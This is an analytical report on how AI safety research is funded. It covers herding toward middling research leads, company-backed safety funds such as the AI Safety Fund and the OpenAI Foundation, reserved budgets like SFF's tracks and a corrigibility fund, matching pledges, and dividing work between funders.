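| No map, and each person tries a different project | 14.6 |
| Map shows the 6, and each person decides alone | 12.0 |
| Map shows the 6, and one person agrees to test an unknown project | 13.3 |
| Map shows the 6, and four people agree to test one unknown project each | 15.4 |

The first two rows come from the paper's formulas, and the other two apply the same numbers to groups that make an agreement. The agreement removes the harm from the map. (The last row beats the first only because the group is sure to have one decent project. If the same five projects had no map, the average would also be 15.4.)

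Hoelzemann and colleagues then tried a version of this online with 180 people. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one example, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. In some of the 720 rounds, players saw what one mountain contained before they started.

Seeing a ruby reduced the share of unknown mountains that a group explored by 38.6 percentage points, compared with seeing nothing. It made groups 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one, but lowered their earnings by only about 5%, because rubies are fairly valuable. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference, and seeing a diamond greatly raised earnings.

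The effect weakened when players had to compete. If a mountain paid only the first three people who chose it, a visible ruby reduced exploration by only about 20 points and had no clear effect on earnings. If it paid only the first person, the ruby had no significant effect.

The same pattern appears in real research on the genes behind diseases. In 1982, researchers found a moderate link between Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, and a gene called APOA1. Much of the later work followed that lead, and nobody identified the gene actually responsible until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, with a similar number of publications.

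Among 5,519 diseases, those whose best early lead was middling were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. (The paper's abstract gives 16 points.) Middling leads might be more common for diseases that are harder to solve, so the researchers also used chance variation in which diseases had them. Scientists tend to study genes that people share with mice first, because the experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of these genes happen to be middling leads, and those diseases also had fewer breakthroughs. In the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, a middling lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 17 points. In the quarter with the most scientists, it made no significant difference.

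### Which AI safety maps carry this risk

The Shallow Review's staff counts show how many people are working on each agenda, not what they have found. They should therefore do little of the harm that a visible ruby does, unless readers take a large staff as a sign of quality.

Endorsements are riskier because they could concentrate funding on a few projects. The founders of grantmaking.ai want a new donor to be able to find 15 projects that several trusted people consider excellent. Those may be good grants, but if every new donor supports the same 15, untested ideas with fewer endorsements will stay that way. The site could reduce this risk by also showing which endorsed projects would test something that nobody else is testing.

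Researchers are probably more prone to the streetlight effect than funders. A funder who cares about the whole field will count the gains to all five people in the example and pay for the test. A researcher who needs a publication and a next job has good reason to follow the middling lead. Sparse coding may be such a lead, since it produces many papers while its practical value remains in dispute, but nobody will know until someone finds a better one.

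Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", which are projects that map the whole search space. Their examples are the Human Genome Project and Landsat, the American programme that photographs the Earth's land from space. Such maps don't guarantee exploration, though. According to the paper, more than two decades after the genome project, approved drugs target fewer than 10% of human genes.

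Mapping the promise of AI safety research agendas would also be harder than mapping places to dig. A satellite can photograph every region in the same way before anyone digs, but nobody can measure the promise of 70 research agendas without doing some of the research. Someone would have to fund pilot projects to produce the map.

The paper also suggests delaying the release of intermediate results unless there is strong evidence that a project is highly valuable. That seems a poor rule for AI safety funders, who could pay twice for the same failed test. They could instead publish a middling result and name who will test the alternatives, which would prevent most of the herding without withholding results.

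Publishing a long list of failed pilots may also discourage readers from exploring. *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) cites experiments in which people explored too little when most attempts disappointed them and a rare one brought a large reward. Publishing what a success would have been worth next to each failure would help readers see why the attempt made sense.

### What has to be added to a map

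Funders could turn the Shallow Review into a rough map of their funding plans with little work. For each of the about 70 agendas, a funder would mark whether it plans to fund new work in the coming year, has no plans to, or hasn't decided. A funder that spent as long on each agenda as Arb Research did would need about 140 hours, but most would need far less because they could rule out many agendas immediately.

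"No plans" would often be the most useful answer, because it lets another funder stop waiting. Some funders might claim to have no plans for work they would actually support, hoping to save money. As on Lightcone Commons, this is mainly a danger for popular labs.

A plan to fund an agenda needs more detail because it may lead other funders to stay away. They need to know how much money the funder has committed, when the commitment expires and whom to ask about it. Without an expiry date, an old commitment can leave an agenda unfunded for years.

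Somebody also has to find out why the gap exists. Brain-like AGI safety has one to five people working on it, and the only funder in its entry is the Astera Institute. Manifund notes that Astera describes itself on its website as primarily backing Simplex, a different research group. Another funder could ask Astera whether it will keep funding the agenda, and ask the researchers whether they know anyone else who could do the work. If they do, the funder can offer that person a salary; otherwise, it would have to pay someone to recruit and train a researcher before it could test the agenda further.

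## Safety funds backed by AI companies

AI companies can afford to fund neglected safety research, and they control things that philanthropists can't buy, such as access to unreleased models. But some safety research would hurt their business, and the funds they have backed so far have mostly paid for tests the companies needed anyway.

### Why rivals share costs, and what they might avoid

The free-riding model fits companies better than it fits philanthropists, because companies mostly care about their own payoffs. Suppose a test of whether AI models can help people make biological weapons would cost $500,000 and be worth $200,000 to each of four companies. None of them would pay for it alone, although it is worth $800,000 to the group. If they split the cost equally, each pays $125,000 and ends up $75,000 better off.

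Companies also need outsiders, because few people will trust a safety test that a company designs for its own product. In 2023 several leading developers promised the White House that they would help third parties find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund, a joint fund for outside research, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an important part of keeping that promise. The fund presumably also helped the companies' reputations.

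Sharing costs doesn't help when companies would rather not see a result published. Suppose a $500,000 study has a 10% chance of showing that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. Publishing that finding would be worth $50m to the public but cost each of the four companies $5m in delayed products. On average, the study is worth $5m to the public and costs the companies $2m in total, so a philanthropist should pay for it, but a company that cares only about profit should not. Bringing in more companies would only increase the number that could lose money.

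Many people at AI companies worry about AI risk, and a disaster could ruin the company that caused it. A company may therefore want to know what a safety study would find, but it can run the study internally and decide later what to publish. So a company-backed fund is most likely to avoid research that would be awkward in public, such as rankings of companies' safety practices or evidence that they should all slow down.

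Independent money matters most for investigations of AI companies. Redwood Research investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood relies on money from Coefficient Giving. If OpenAI had paid for the investigation, readers would have had more reason to doubt the findings.

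### The AI Safety Fund from 2023 to 2026

The AI Safety Fund started with more than $10m. Besides the four companies, its backers were Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The launch announcement gave only a combined total, so it isn't clear how much came from the companies.

From the start, the fund's main purpose was to develop evaluations and methods for red teaming, in which people probe a model to find out what harm it could do. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran the fund with help from an advisory committee, which was to include independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience.

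For its first round of grants, the AI Safety Fund invited specific researchers instead of holding an open competition (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, April 2024). They were to work on evaluations, red teaming and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The fund would pay only for research on model versions that companies had already deployed.

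By mid-2025, researchers had finished two tests for biological risks with the fund's support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one, a set of 322 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, about troubleshooting virology experiments. For the other, the research firm Nemesys Insights produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

The AI Safety Fund opened its next round to anyone in late 2024, with calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Its cybersecurity *RFP* (2024) offered $350,000–$600,000 for projects lasting up to a year, which is enough to test a new idea seriously. Proposals were due on 20 January 2025.

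Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. In December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who received over $5m in total. The announcement came almost eleven months after the cybersecurity deadline, although the grantees may have heard sooner.

The Forum plans to spend the fund's remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". It hasn't named the bottlenecks or said how much is left. By 1 November 2026, Manifund had found no new grants or announcements from the fund that year, and concluded that the fund appeared to be winding down. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was about 16 times the fund's original $10m.

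### Whether the grants reached neglected agendas

The 11 projects announced in December 2025 fall into five groups.

| Topic | Grants | Grantees and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 4 | Caltech (detecting disguised protein threats); Faculty AI (automated red teaming); FutureHouse (benchmarks for designing experiments); SecureBio (whether agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm) |
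| Cyberattacks | 3 | Morgan State University (how people perform with and without AI tools); Nemesys Insights (a benchmark and a study of people using AI); University of Illinois (agents that can operate a computer) |
| Groups of AIs | 2 | Institute for Decentralized AI (oversight of networks of agents); University of Toronto (how agents regulate one another with sanctions) |
| Scheming | 1 | Apollo Research (monitors that watch an agent's behaviour for signs of scheming) |
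| Attacks on safeguards | 1 | FAR AI (the gap between models' defences and their attackers) |

This sorting relies on the projects' titles and the grantees' specialisms. FutureHouse and SecureBio, for example, both work on biology, but neither project's title mentions it.

Seven of the 11 grants fund work on biology or cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum has its own programmes on both. Its members need tests in these areas because they check before a major release whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The fund therefore mostly served needs that the companies already had.

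The two projects on groups of AIs are the best evidence of exploration, because the Forum announced them six months before Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others launched their $10m call on multi-agent safety. Toronto's question also seems unlikely to have come from a company's release checklist. Apollo's monitors are control research, which is less crowded than interpretability but has attracted other funders. None of the 11 titles suggests work on agent foundations, corrigibility or interpretability.

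Within cybersecurity, the fund seems to have chosen the more conventional topics. Its call gave four examples of research: realistic tests of cyberattacks, studies of how much AI helps people, tests developed with psychologists, and forecasts of how AI will affect cybersecurity. The three winning titles fit the first two examples, and none mentions psychology or forecasting. None of the 11 titles mentions synthetic content, although that was the subject of a call.

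These could still be good grants. A biology test that all the main developers use might prevent more harm than a new definition of "agent", and without a joint fund, each company might have waited for another to pay for the test. But a funder who wanted somebody to try a neglected agenda would have been wrong to rely on the AI Safety Fund to support it.

### Can company money pay for independent research?

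A company-backed fund can judge every proposal fairly and still avoid whole subjects, because somebody chooses the topics before anyone applies. Researchers may also hold back criticism of companies that could later fund or hire them. Checking the published papers for errors wouldn't reveal either problem, because neither requires anyone to tamper with results.

Defenders of these funds can point to their independent administration. Meridian, not the companies, ran the AI Safety Fund's first two rounds of applications, and applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. The cybersecurity call stated that criticism of the fund's backers would not disqualify a proposal. That assurance protected a researcher who wanted to show that OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards don't work, but it did much less for someone who wanted to study whether the companies were moving too fast, because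 no call covered that subject.

Meridian's independence also had limits. In *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian Institute promised to draw on the expertise of the Forum's member companies. This was sensible for designing tests but gave the companies some influence over priorities. Since Meridian closed, the Forum, which is the companies' industry body, has managed the fund. The companies didn't cause this change, but the Forum could have looked for another outside administrator.

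Philanthropic co-funders are another possible safeguard, since they could insist on topics that the companies would rather avoid, but a weak one, because they may have ties to the industry themselves. Among the AI Safety Fund's individual backers, Tallinn was an early investor in AI companies and Schmidt used to run Google. It would be better for co-funders to reserve part of the money for research that the companies wouldn't choose, and to have someone with no connection to the companies spend it.

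The cybersecurity call allowed the fund to pass strong proposals on to other philanthropists, with the applicants' permission. Other funders should copy this provision, because a project that was too awkward for the companies to support could then get independent funding without a new application.

Contracts can help too. In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2m to a research network on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026), the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings. These terms would suit exploratory grants especially well, but they don't affect which questions the company pays for.

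Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Manifund reports that Astralis also refuses money from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Astralis has good reason to be strict because it mostly funds governance work and is considering the oversight of AI companies. A policy group that calls for tougher rules on OpenAI will be more convincing if it doesn't take money from OpenAI's staff.

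The same rule makes less sense for a fund that supports technical research, because other researchers can repeat a test regardless of who paid for it. The rule will also exclude more money over time, since much of the new philanthropic money that funders expect will come from AI company employees who own shares in their employers. Some of those employees may be unusually good at spotting neglected agendas. A technical fund could accept their money but give them no say over grants that affect their employer.

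Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI companies. In October 2026, it said that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all the shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient would have no stake in companies its policy grants might affect.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation can't easily do the same, because its wealth comes from its large stake in OpenAI. If it paid for research that led to costly restrictions on OpenAI's products, it would have less money for everything else.

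OpenAI had already funded outside alignment research on a smaller scale. In December 2023 it announced the $10m Superalignment Fast Grants, with support from Schmidt, for research on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. The topics included interpretability and weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. This work was more exploratory than the AI Safety Fund's tests of deployed models. OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team in May 2024, but some awards appear in later records. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page in a directory of funders, lists $950,000 each for UC Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon in 2025.

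The foundation works on a far larger scale. The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits* reported that the foundation had committed $25bn to health research and "AI resilience", without saying how quickly it would spend the money. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130m in AI resilience grants. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $250m over the whole year, more than an eighth of the total AI safety giving Manifund expects.

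That estimate may overstate the money that researchers will receive in 2026. Manifund also relays a report that the foundation had disbursed nearly $200m across all its programmes, including health, by late September. It had approved agreements worth over $750m, so the $250m estimate is more plausible if it includes grants that the foundation will pay later.

Only part of the money will go to alignment research. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, keeping people in control of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. So the foundation could spend the full $250m without testing any neglected alignment agenda.

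The OpenAI Foundation has publicly named three people on its AI resilience team, led by Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders. If three people directed $250m, each would be responsible for about $83m, compared with roughly $13m per person at Coefficient, based on Manifund's estimate of 75 staff. Three people couldn't properly assess hundreds of $200,000 pilots, so they will probably make large grants to organisations they already know. The foundation could still pay for pilots by giving budgets to regrantors. It is also hiring a programme officer for AI model safety.

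Researchers can't apply to the foundation for AI safety funding, so an unusual agenda can get funded only if the team hears about it some other way. As of 1 November, the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI resilience grants, so other funders couldn't see which agendas it had already funded.

The OpenAI Foundation has disclosed more about its grants for other causes than about its AI resilience grants. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) named some of the projects sharing more than $125m in health data grants. In October, *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) listed all 163 nonprofits sharing $50m for community projects. The AI resilience grants may involve sensitive security work, or may not be final. Even so, the foundation could publish the topics and amounts now and add the grantees' names later.

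### Experts from Mercor and computing from NVIDIA

Mercor, which supplies AI companies with experts who help train their models, announced a $5m safety fund in September 2026. The fund accepts applications at any time from universities, nonprofits and some companies in the United States and Britain. Independent researchers would need an institution to receive the money. Mercor lists six interests, including interpretability, misalignment, and whether models can detect when they are being tested. Other funders already support most of these.

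The fund's most unusual offer is time from experts on Mercor's platform. The UK AI Security Institute wanted someone to test a new version of debate on people, which might need chemists or lawyers to judge arguments in their own fields. Many academic teams would struggle to recruit these experts, but Mercor could do so easily. Mercor hasn't reserved any of the fund's $5m for such tests, so all of it could go to more familiar work.

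In October 2026 NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, pledged $250m of computing for British safety research. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reported that the pledge averages $50m a year for five years and will be provided as computing capacity instead of cash. The research will cover the safety of AI agents, the security of open models, and defences against real-world threats. Groups led by Oxford University and University College London are taking part, as is Imperial College. At the time, NVIDIA hadn't settled which cloud companies would supply the computing, or on what terms.

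Free computing would let a sparse-coding team that already has salaries do much more, but it would barely help an agent foundations researcher who works with pen and paper. Even experimental researchers need salaries, so NVIDIA's pledge will support exploration only if another funder pays people with untested ideas. The Alignment Project's remaining grantees or a future call could combine salaries with free computing.

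NVIDIA also has an interest in continued AI progress. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's capabilities and safety must improve together, according to trend.at's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026). Plenty of useful research is compatible with that view, but a study of how to slow the growth of computing would fit it poorly.

Other companies have offered support close to their own business. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own service, to use on safety research with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company had just released two such models. The announcement's list of topics is deliberately incomplete, so a researcher could propose something new, and the full amount could cover the computing for a small pilot.

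### Research that needs a company's help

Companies could do the most for exploration by letting outsiders study things they normally keep private. Developmental interpretability researchers, for example, need copies of a model saved at many stages of its training. They can train small models themselves, but to find out whether the method works on the most advanced ones, they need a company to share its copies. Research on what models do before safety training, or on how companies' own staff use AI agents, also requires access that philanthropic money can't buy unless a company agrees.

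Defenders of company-backed funds can therefore argue that some conflict of interest is worth accepting. The argument is good in principle, but it doesn't help the AI Safety Fund much, because the fund restricted its grants to research on deployed models. Outsiders can already study many of these as ordinary customers. The restriction kept the research relevant to products in use and avoided exposing trade secrets, but it ruled out some of the agendas the companies were best placed to support. Mercor hasn't promised access to any developer's private models either, and NVIDIA is offering computing power.

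A company could give researchers saved copies of a model, while an independent funder names the agenda, chooses the researchers and pays their salaries. The company would have the right to delay publication briefly for a security check, but not to block an embarrassing result. It could still refuse to take part, but other funders would then know that the agenda was untested, and why.

The Forum could try this with the money left in the AI Safety Fund. It would need to choose one bottleneck that outsiders can't study without private access, persuade a member company to provide that access, and announce who is responsible for the test and when the results are due. A project of the usual size would cost $350,000–$600,000, and a narrow scope would make it easier to agree in advance on what counts as success.

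## Reserved budgets and agreed division of work

Philanthropic funders have already made some narrow promises of this kind. They have set money aside for a topic, offered money on condition that others join in, and handed a whole task to another organisation. These promises help exploration only if they bind the funder, and some hardly do.

### The Freedom and Fairness tracks

A set-aside is money reserved in advance for a named agenda, viewpoint or type of work. Two tracks in SFF's main round appear to be set-asides. The Freedom track is for work on how to avoid concentrations of authority, and the Fairness track is for work on how AI can empower the disempowered. Applicants can flag a project for either track, and the evaluators change from round to round. For 2026, SFF announced a budget of $2–4m for each of these tracks and $10–20m for the round's Main track.

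| Track | Planned evaluators, 2026 | Budget, 2026 | Recommended, 2025 | Recommended, 2026 | Average per evaluator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10–20m | $14.97m | $13.49m | $2.2m |
| Freedom | 3 | $2–4m | $13.99m | $31.22m | $10.4m |
| Fairness | 3 | $2–4m | $1.80m | $8.02m | $2.7m |

The 2026 recommendations reported by Manifund exclude the $10.40m that SFF attributes to its simulated average evaluator. The Freedom track recommended almost eight times the top of its $2–4m range. SFF had announced the same range for 2025, when the track recommended $14m, so other funders had little reason to rely on it.

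These totals group the money by who recommended it rather than by its purpose. Evaluators in any track of the main round can recommend any eligible project. In 2025, applications flagged for freedom received $11.82m from all evaluators, but the three Freedom evaluators recommended $13.99m, so at least $2.17m of their money went to applications that weren't flagged for freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund said that evaluators had crossed track boundaries "substantially".

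The Freedom evaluators also championed most of the 2025 money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PIBBSS. They recommended $195,000 for Timaeus, compared with $80,000 from the Main track, although its work on developmental interpretability has little to do with concentrations of authority. They also recommended $211,000 for the Topos Institute, which works on applied category theory, compared with $7,000 from the Main track. These three evaluators supported some unusual research more than the Main track did because of their own tastes, and the next three might have quite different ones.

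The Fairness track puts a label to better use by bringing in evaluators the funders might not otherwise have chosen. In 2025 its evaluators were the only ones to recommend money for a responsible-AI lab at Cornell, the AI & Democracy Foundation and a Berkeley collaboration. Those three grants made up more than a quarter of the track's $1.80m. But the track fell short of its $2m minimum in a year when SFF as a whole recommended far more than it had forecast. A project that depended on the Fairness budget could therefore have gone unfunded even though there was plenty of money.

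### Rounds with their own money

SFF's themed rounds for 2026 are stricter. They cover climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment, with an estimated $2–4m each from Jaan Tallinn. The organisers pick evaluators with relevant backgrounds, who can consider only applications for their round's theme. Speculators, the people who make SFF's fast early grants, can move an application into a themed round if they think it has a better chance there.

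SFF says the themes are meant to support work it may not have funded in earlier rounds. That is a good reason to reserve money, because evaluators who rank all proposals together will keep choosing what they already like. But none of the three themes is an AI safety research agenda. SFF expected to announce the results by the end of November.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a closer match in 2024, a round devoted to flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are proposed additions to AI chips that could check or enforce rules on the chips' use, such as a limit on the size of a training run. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives the round's total as $4.1m, slightly above the $1–4m estimate. SFF's general round that year came to $19.86m.

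The flexHEGs round is probably the clearest case of reserving money for a particular technical agenda in AI safety. Established teams in other areas couldn't compete for that money. But Tallinn lists hardware-level controls among his priorities, so he was reserving money for something he already believed in. An agenda that no wealthy donor believes in won't get its own round this way.

### Can a platform stay neutral?

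Lightcone Commons has no tracks because Habryka, its founder, wants it to stay neutral. He has a point. If Lightcone Commons reserved a tenth of every round for agent foundations, a funder who thought the agenda was hopeless would have a reason to leave, and applicants would start lobbying it about next year's topics.

But a platform without tracks still affects which agendas get money. Habryka personally selects any evaluators that funders don't bring themselves, and an agenda that none of the evaluators understands will do badly even if nobody decides against it.

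Funders could fix this without asking Lightcone to pick topics. A funder with $2m could publicly commit $200,000 to tests of one agenda, name an evaluator to choose the grants, and put that evaluator at the top of its list. The software would not need to change. The funder would only have to give up its right to change its mind about that $200,000 before the round closes.

### A fund for one agenda

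Peter McCluskey, a long-time donor to alignment research, did something similar for corrigibility after talking to Max Harms. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*, Harms argued that nearly all safety funding goes to evaluations, control or interpretability, and that the number of people working directly on corrigibility is "vanishingly tiny". The fund planned to split its promised $200,000 or more about equally between grants and prizes for finished work.

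Early on, Harms had received only four grant requests. By the August deadline he had more than 100, totaling about $2.5m, and he chose eight.

| Grantee | Grant | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Kahn | $35,000 | A test of corrigible behaviour, and an attempt to train models to be corrigible above all else |
| Jared Glover | $20,000 | How models represent corrigibility internally |
| Florian Dietz | $20,000 | A separate channel for a model to flag its own misbehaviour |
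| Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu | $20,000 | A mathematical definition of corrigibility, with proofs |
| Rubi Hudson | $20,000 | Predictions that show which considerations drive an AI's actions |
| Alfaxad Eyembe | $12,500 | Games that demonstrate corrigibility |
| Ben Saudek | $3,000 | A much smaller attempt to train a corrigible model |
| Nick R. | $1,500 | A pilot study of AIs that override people's decisions for their own good |

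Putting one specialist in charge seems to have helped. Harms read every application, which no SFF evaluator could realistically do. He wrote in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* that he had rejected early proposals from several eventual grantees, who then returned with much better ideas. A general fund would probably not have considered them again after the first rejection.

The number of applications also suggests that researchers seemed scarce partly because too few funders were asking for this work. But this evidence is limited, since Harms initially judged about three-quarters of the applications unpromising. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* names nine more projects that he strongly considered. At the median request of $25,000, another funder could support all nine for about $225,000.

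A named agenda can still have neglected parts. Harms said that almost nobody proposed philosophical work, a mathematical definition of corrigibility, or research on how corrigibility relates to AI welfare. Many applicants wanted to check whether current models behave incorrigibly, which he considers easy and not very interesting.

The fund isn't mainly exploratory either. Harms wrote that much of the benefit he hopes for is indirect, and that moving someone from capabilities research into alignment would matter far more than the project the grant pays for. That may be a sensible use of $132,000, but it means a grant could succeed by his standards without other funders learning much about corrigibility. They are most likely to learn something from Kahn's and Saudek's training experiments, which will show whether a model trained this way behaves as the theory predicts.

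Harms, the person in charge, also developed one of the agenda's main approaches, so he might be slow to notice if it failed. His main safeguard is to pay for criticism. One commenter argued that publishing corrigibility research is harmful, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence could use it to do terrible things. Harms replied that research on this danger is eligible, and that he had already set aside prize money for a critic.

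By the end of September the fund had paid $75,000 in prizes, which together with its grants was already enough to keep its promise. Prizes let a funder pay for results without having to predict them, and Harms is willing to reward negative results. However, researchers need another source of income while they do the work. Prizes alone may also not keep people on a topic. An earlier contest, described in *Announcing AI Alignment Awards*, offered up to $100,000 for work on corrigibility and one other problem, and Harms still found very few people in the field.

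### Conditional money

A funder can also promise money on condition that others give too. Tallinn's $10m for Lightcone Commons depended on other funders giving another $10m. At launch, they had tentatively offered about $14.3m, including at least $5m from two anonymous donors. Without those two donors, the total would have fallen about $700,000 short of the condition. Their $5m could therefore have decided whether the platform received both that money and Tallinn's $10m, which gave them a strong reason to take part.

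SFF uses the same incentive for individual projects. In 2025, $9.7m of the $34.3m it recommended was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) describes a match for a whole fund, in which Open Philanthropy offered the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 that small donors gave, up to $3.5m.

Offers to match donations can increase the total given, but they don't by themselves change what gets tested. Suppose donors plan to give $1m to established labs, and a large funder has another $1m. If the funder offers to match donations dollar for dollar, the donors give an extra $300,000.

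| What the large funder does | Established labs get | Two untested pilots get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $1m to the labs unconditionally | $2.0m | $0 | $2.0m |
| Matches any donation, up to $1m | $2.3m | $0 | $2.3m |
| Reserves $200,000 of the match for the pilots | $1.9m | $400,000 | $2.3m |

The last two offers raise the same amount, but only the last one pays for tests of new agendas. It works only if some donors accept the offer for the pilots. They might, because a dollar-for-dollar match splits the cost equally, which was enough in the earlier model to make the agenda with a 15% chance worth testing. For an agenda with a 10% chance, the match would have to cover about 71% of the cost. A funder who wants matching to encourage exploration should therefore offer better rates for less popular agendas.

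SFF's programme may instead favour organisations that already have donors. In 2025 its software boosted applicants who accepted matching pledges, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise. An organisation with loyal donors can easily accept such a pledge, while someone starting an untested agenda may not know any donors. PIBBSS took $994,000 of its $1.01m as matching pledges, but the much smaller Agent Foundations Field Network took none. Lightcone Commons plans to drop the boost and let evaluators decide how much a match is worth.

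SFF is offering a $5–20m prize for starting inspections in which AI companies help check one another's security, under independent supervision, before they release a model. Tallinn will contribute at least $5m, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5m. A funder could make the same kind of offer for a test of a neglected agenda, although a prize doesn't ensure that anyone will attempt it.

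### Handing a task to another funder

Coefficient Giving used to fund graduate study, unpaid internships or a few months of independent work for people moving into careers that reduce catastrophic risks. In September 2026 it handed this programme to BlueDot Impact, along with a grant to support it.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* explains that the two organisations began evaluating applications jointly in May, before BlueDot took over, while Coefficient still made the final decisions. BlueDot could therefore learn how Coefficient judged borderline cases, and applicants were never left without a funder. Coefficient now sends them to BlueDot, so it is clear who is responsible. Applicants may also get faster answers, since BlueDot decides on career grants in 12 days on average, whereas Coefficient aimed for six weeks.

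The handover also had drawbacks. Applicants rejected by one funder could previously try the other, but now only one funder assesses them. BlueDot's career grants are for people moving into AI safety or biosecurity, while Coefficient's programme was open to anyone who might reduce global catastrophic risks or improve the long-term future, so an applicant who wants to work on nuclear risk may no longer fit. Coefficient also remains a major funder of BlueDot, so the arrangement depends on Coefficient's continued funding.

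Funders could hand over a research agenda in the same way. Coefficient might give a smaller funder $2m for agent foundations, review proposals with it for four months, and then refer every new applicant in that field to it. But BlueDot's agreement covers career grants, which are a type of grant rather than an agenda, so BlueDot could fulfil it by helping a hundred people move into interpretability. Manifund's bulletin covers about 25 funders and programmes but describes no agreement between funders to divide up untested research agendas.

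### How funders shared out the human genome

Biologists have divided research this way on a large scale. In the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, funders in several countries paid different centres to read different parts of human DNA. The US Department of Energy's laboratories took chromosomes 5, 16 and 19, a French centre took chromosome 14, and Japanese and German teams worked on chromosome 21. Britain's Sanger Centre, funded by the Wellcome Trust, read about a third of the genome.

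This made someone responsible for long stretches of DNA that few scientists would have chosen to study. Most would have gone straight to genes with a suspected link to a disease. The centres also agreed to publish their data within about a day, so that nobody had to repeat the work. When a private company announced a rival project in 1998, the Wellcome Trust doubled its funding so that the Sanger Centre could take on a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The project finished in 2003, two years early.

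AI safety funders would find this harder to copy than it sounds. Chromosomes have agreed boundaries, and another laboratory can check a sequence. The centres also had a method that already worked, so they were dividing up routine production more than exploratory research. This got the dull parts done, but the parts that needed new ideas had to wait. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the project's methods couldn't read, and a different group of scientists filled in nearly all of it only in 2022.

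### Quotas, old categories and broken promises

Reserved budgets haven't obviously led anyone to spend money on bad projects just to use it up, which is the usual objection to them. SFF's Fairness evaluators recommended less than their minimum in 2025, and Harms believes merely acceptable applicants should usually get nothing. In the earlier example, where a successful pilot led to a net gain of $15m, a $200,000 pilot was worth funding at any chance of success above about 1.3%. So a reserve can be worthwhile even if many of its projects look weak.

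Funding a weak team does more damage than funding a weak idea, because if the team runs a poor test and reports failure, other funders may write off an agenda that nobody has properly examined. The manager of a reserved budget should therefore be free to keep the money for another year and to spend some of it on finding a better team.

Reserved categories can also remain after the reasons for them have gone. A funder that set aside money for sparse coding in 2023 might reasonably want to spend it on something else by now. Coefficient once ran a separate scholarship for biosecurity, then merged it into its general career programme and said it might separate the two again. Changing categories is good, provided that funders announce the change. An end date and a review by someone who doesn't work on the agenda would help, as long as the date leaves enough time to test the agenda properly.

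The most serious risk is that a funder breaks its promise, because other funders will have stayed away from the work assigned to it. Lightcone Commons can ban a funder that fails to pay, but the researcher still goes unpaid, and the threat of missing future rounds won't deter a funder that has lost its money.

Several funders could run out of money at once. Chen asked people who know the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought the real figure was, if anything, higher. Suppose five funders have each taken one agenda, and each has a 10% chance of failing to pay. The chance that all five agendas lose their funding is 1 in 100,000 if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if the only possible cause is a crash in AI shares that would stop all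 five funders paying.

A funder can remove most of this risk by giving the full cost of the test, in cash, to an independent charity on the day it makes the promise. The charity would pay the researchers in stages and return any remaining money if the test ended early. Even a fairly small funder could afford to do this for a $200,000 pilot.
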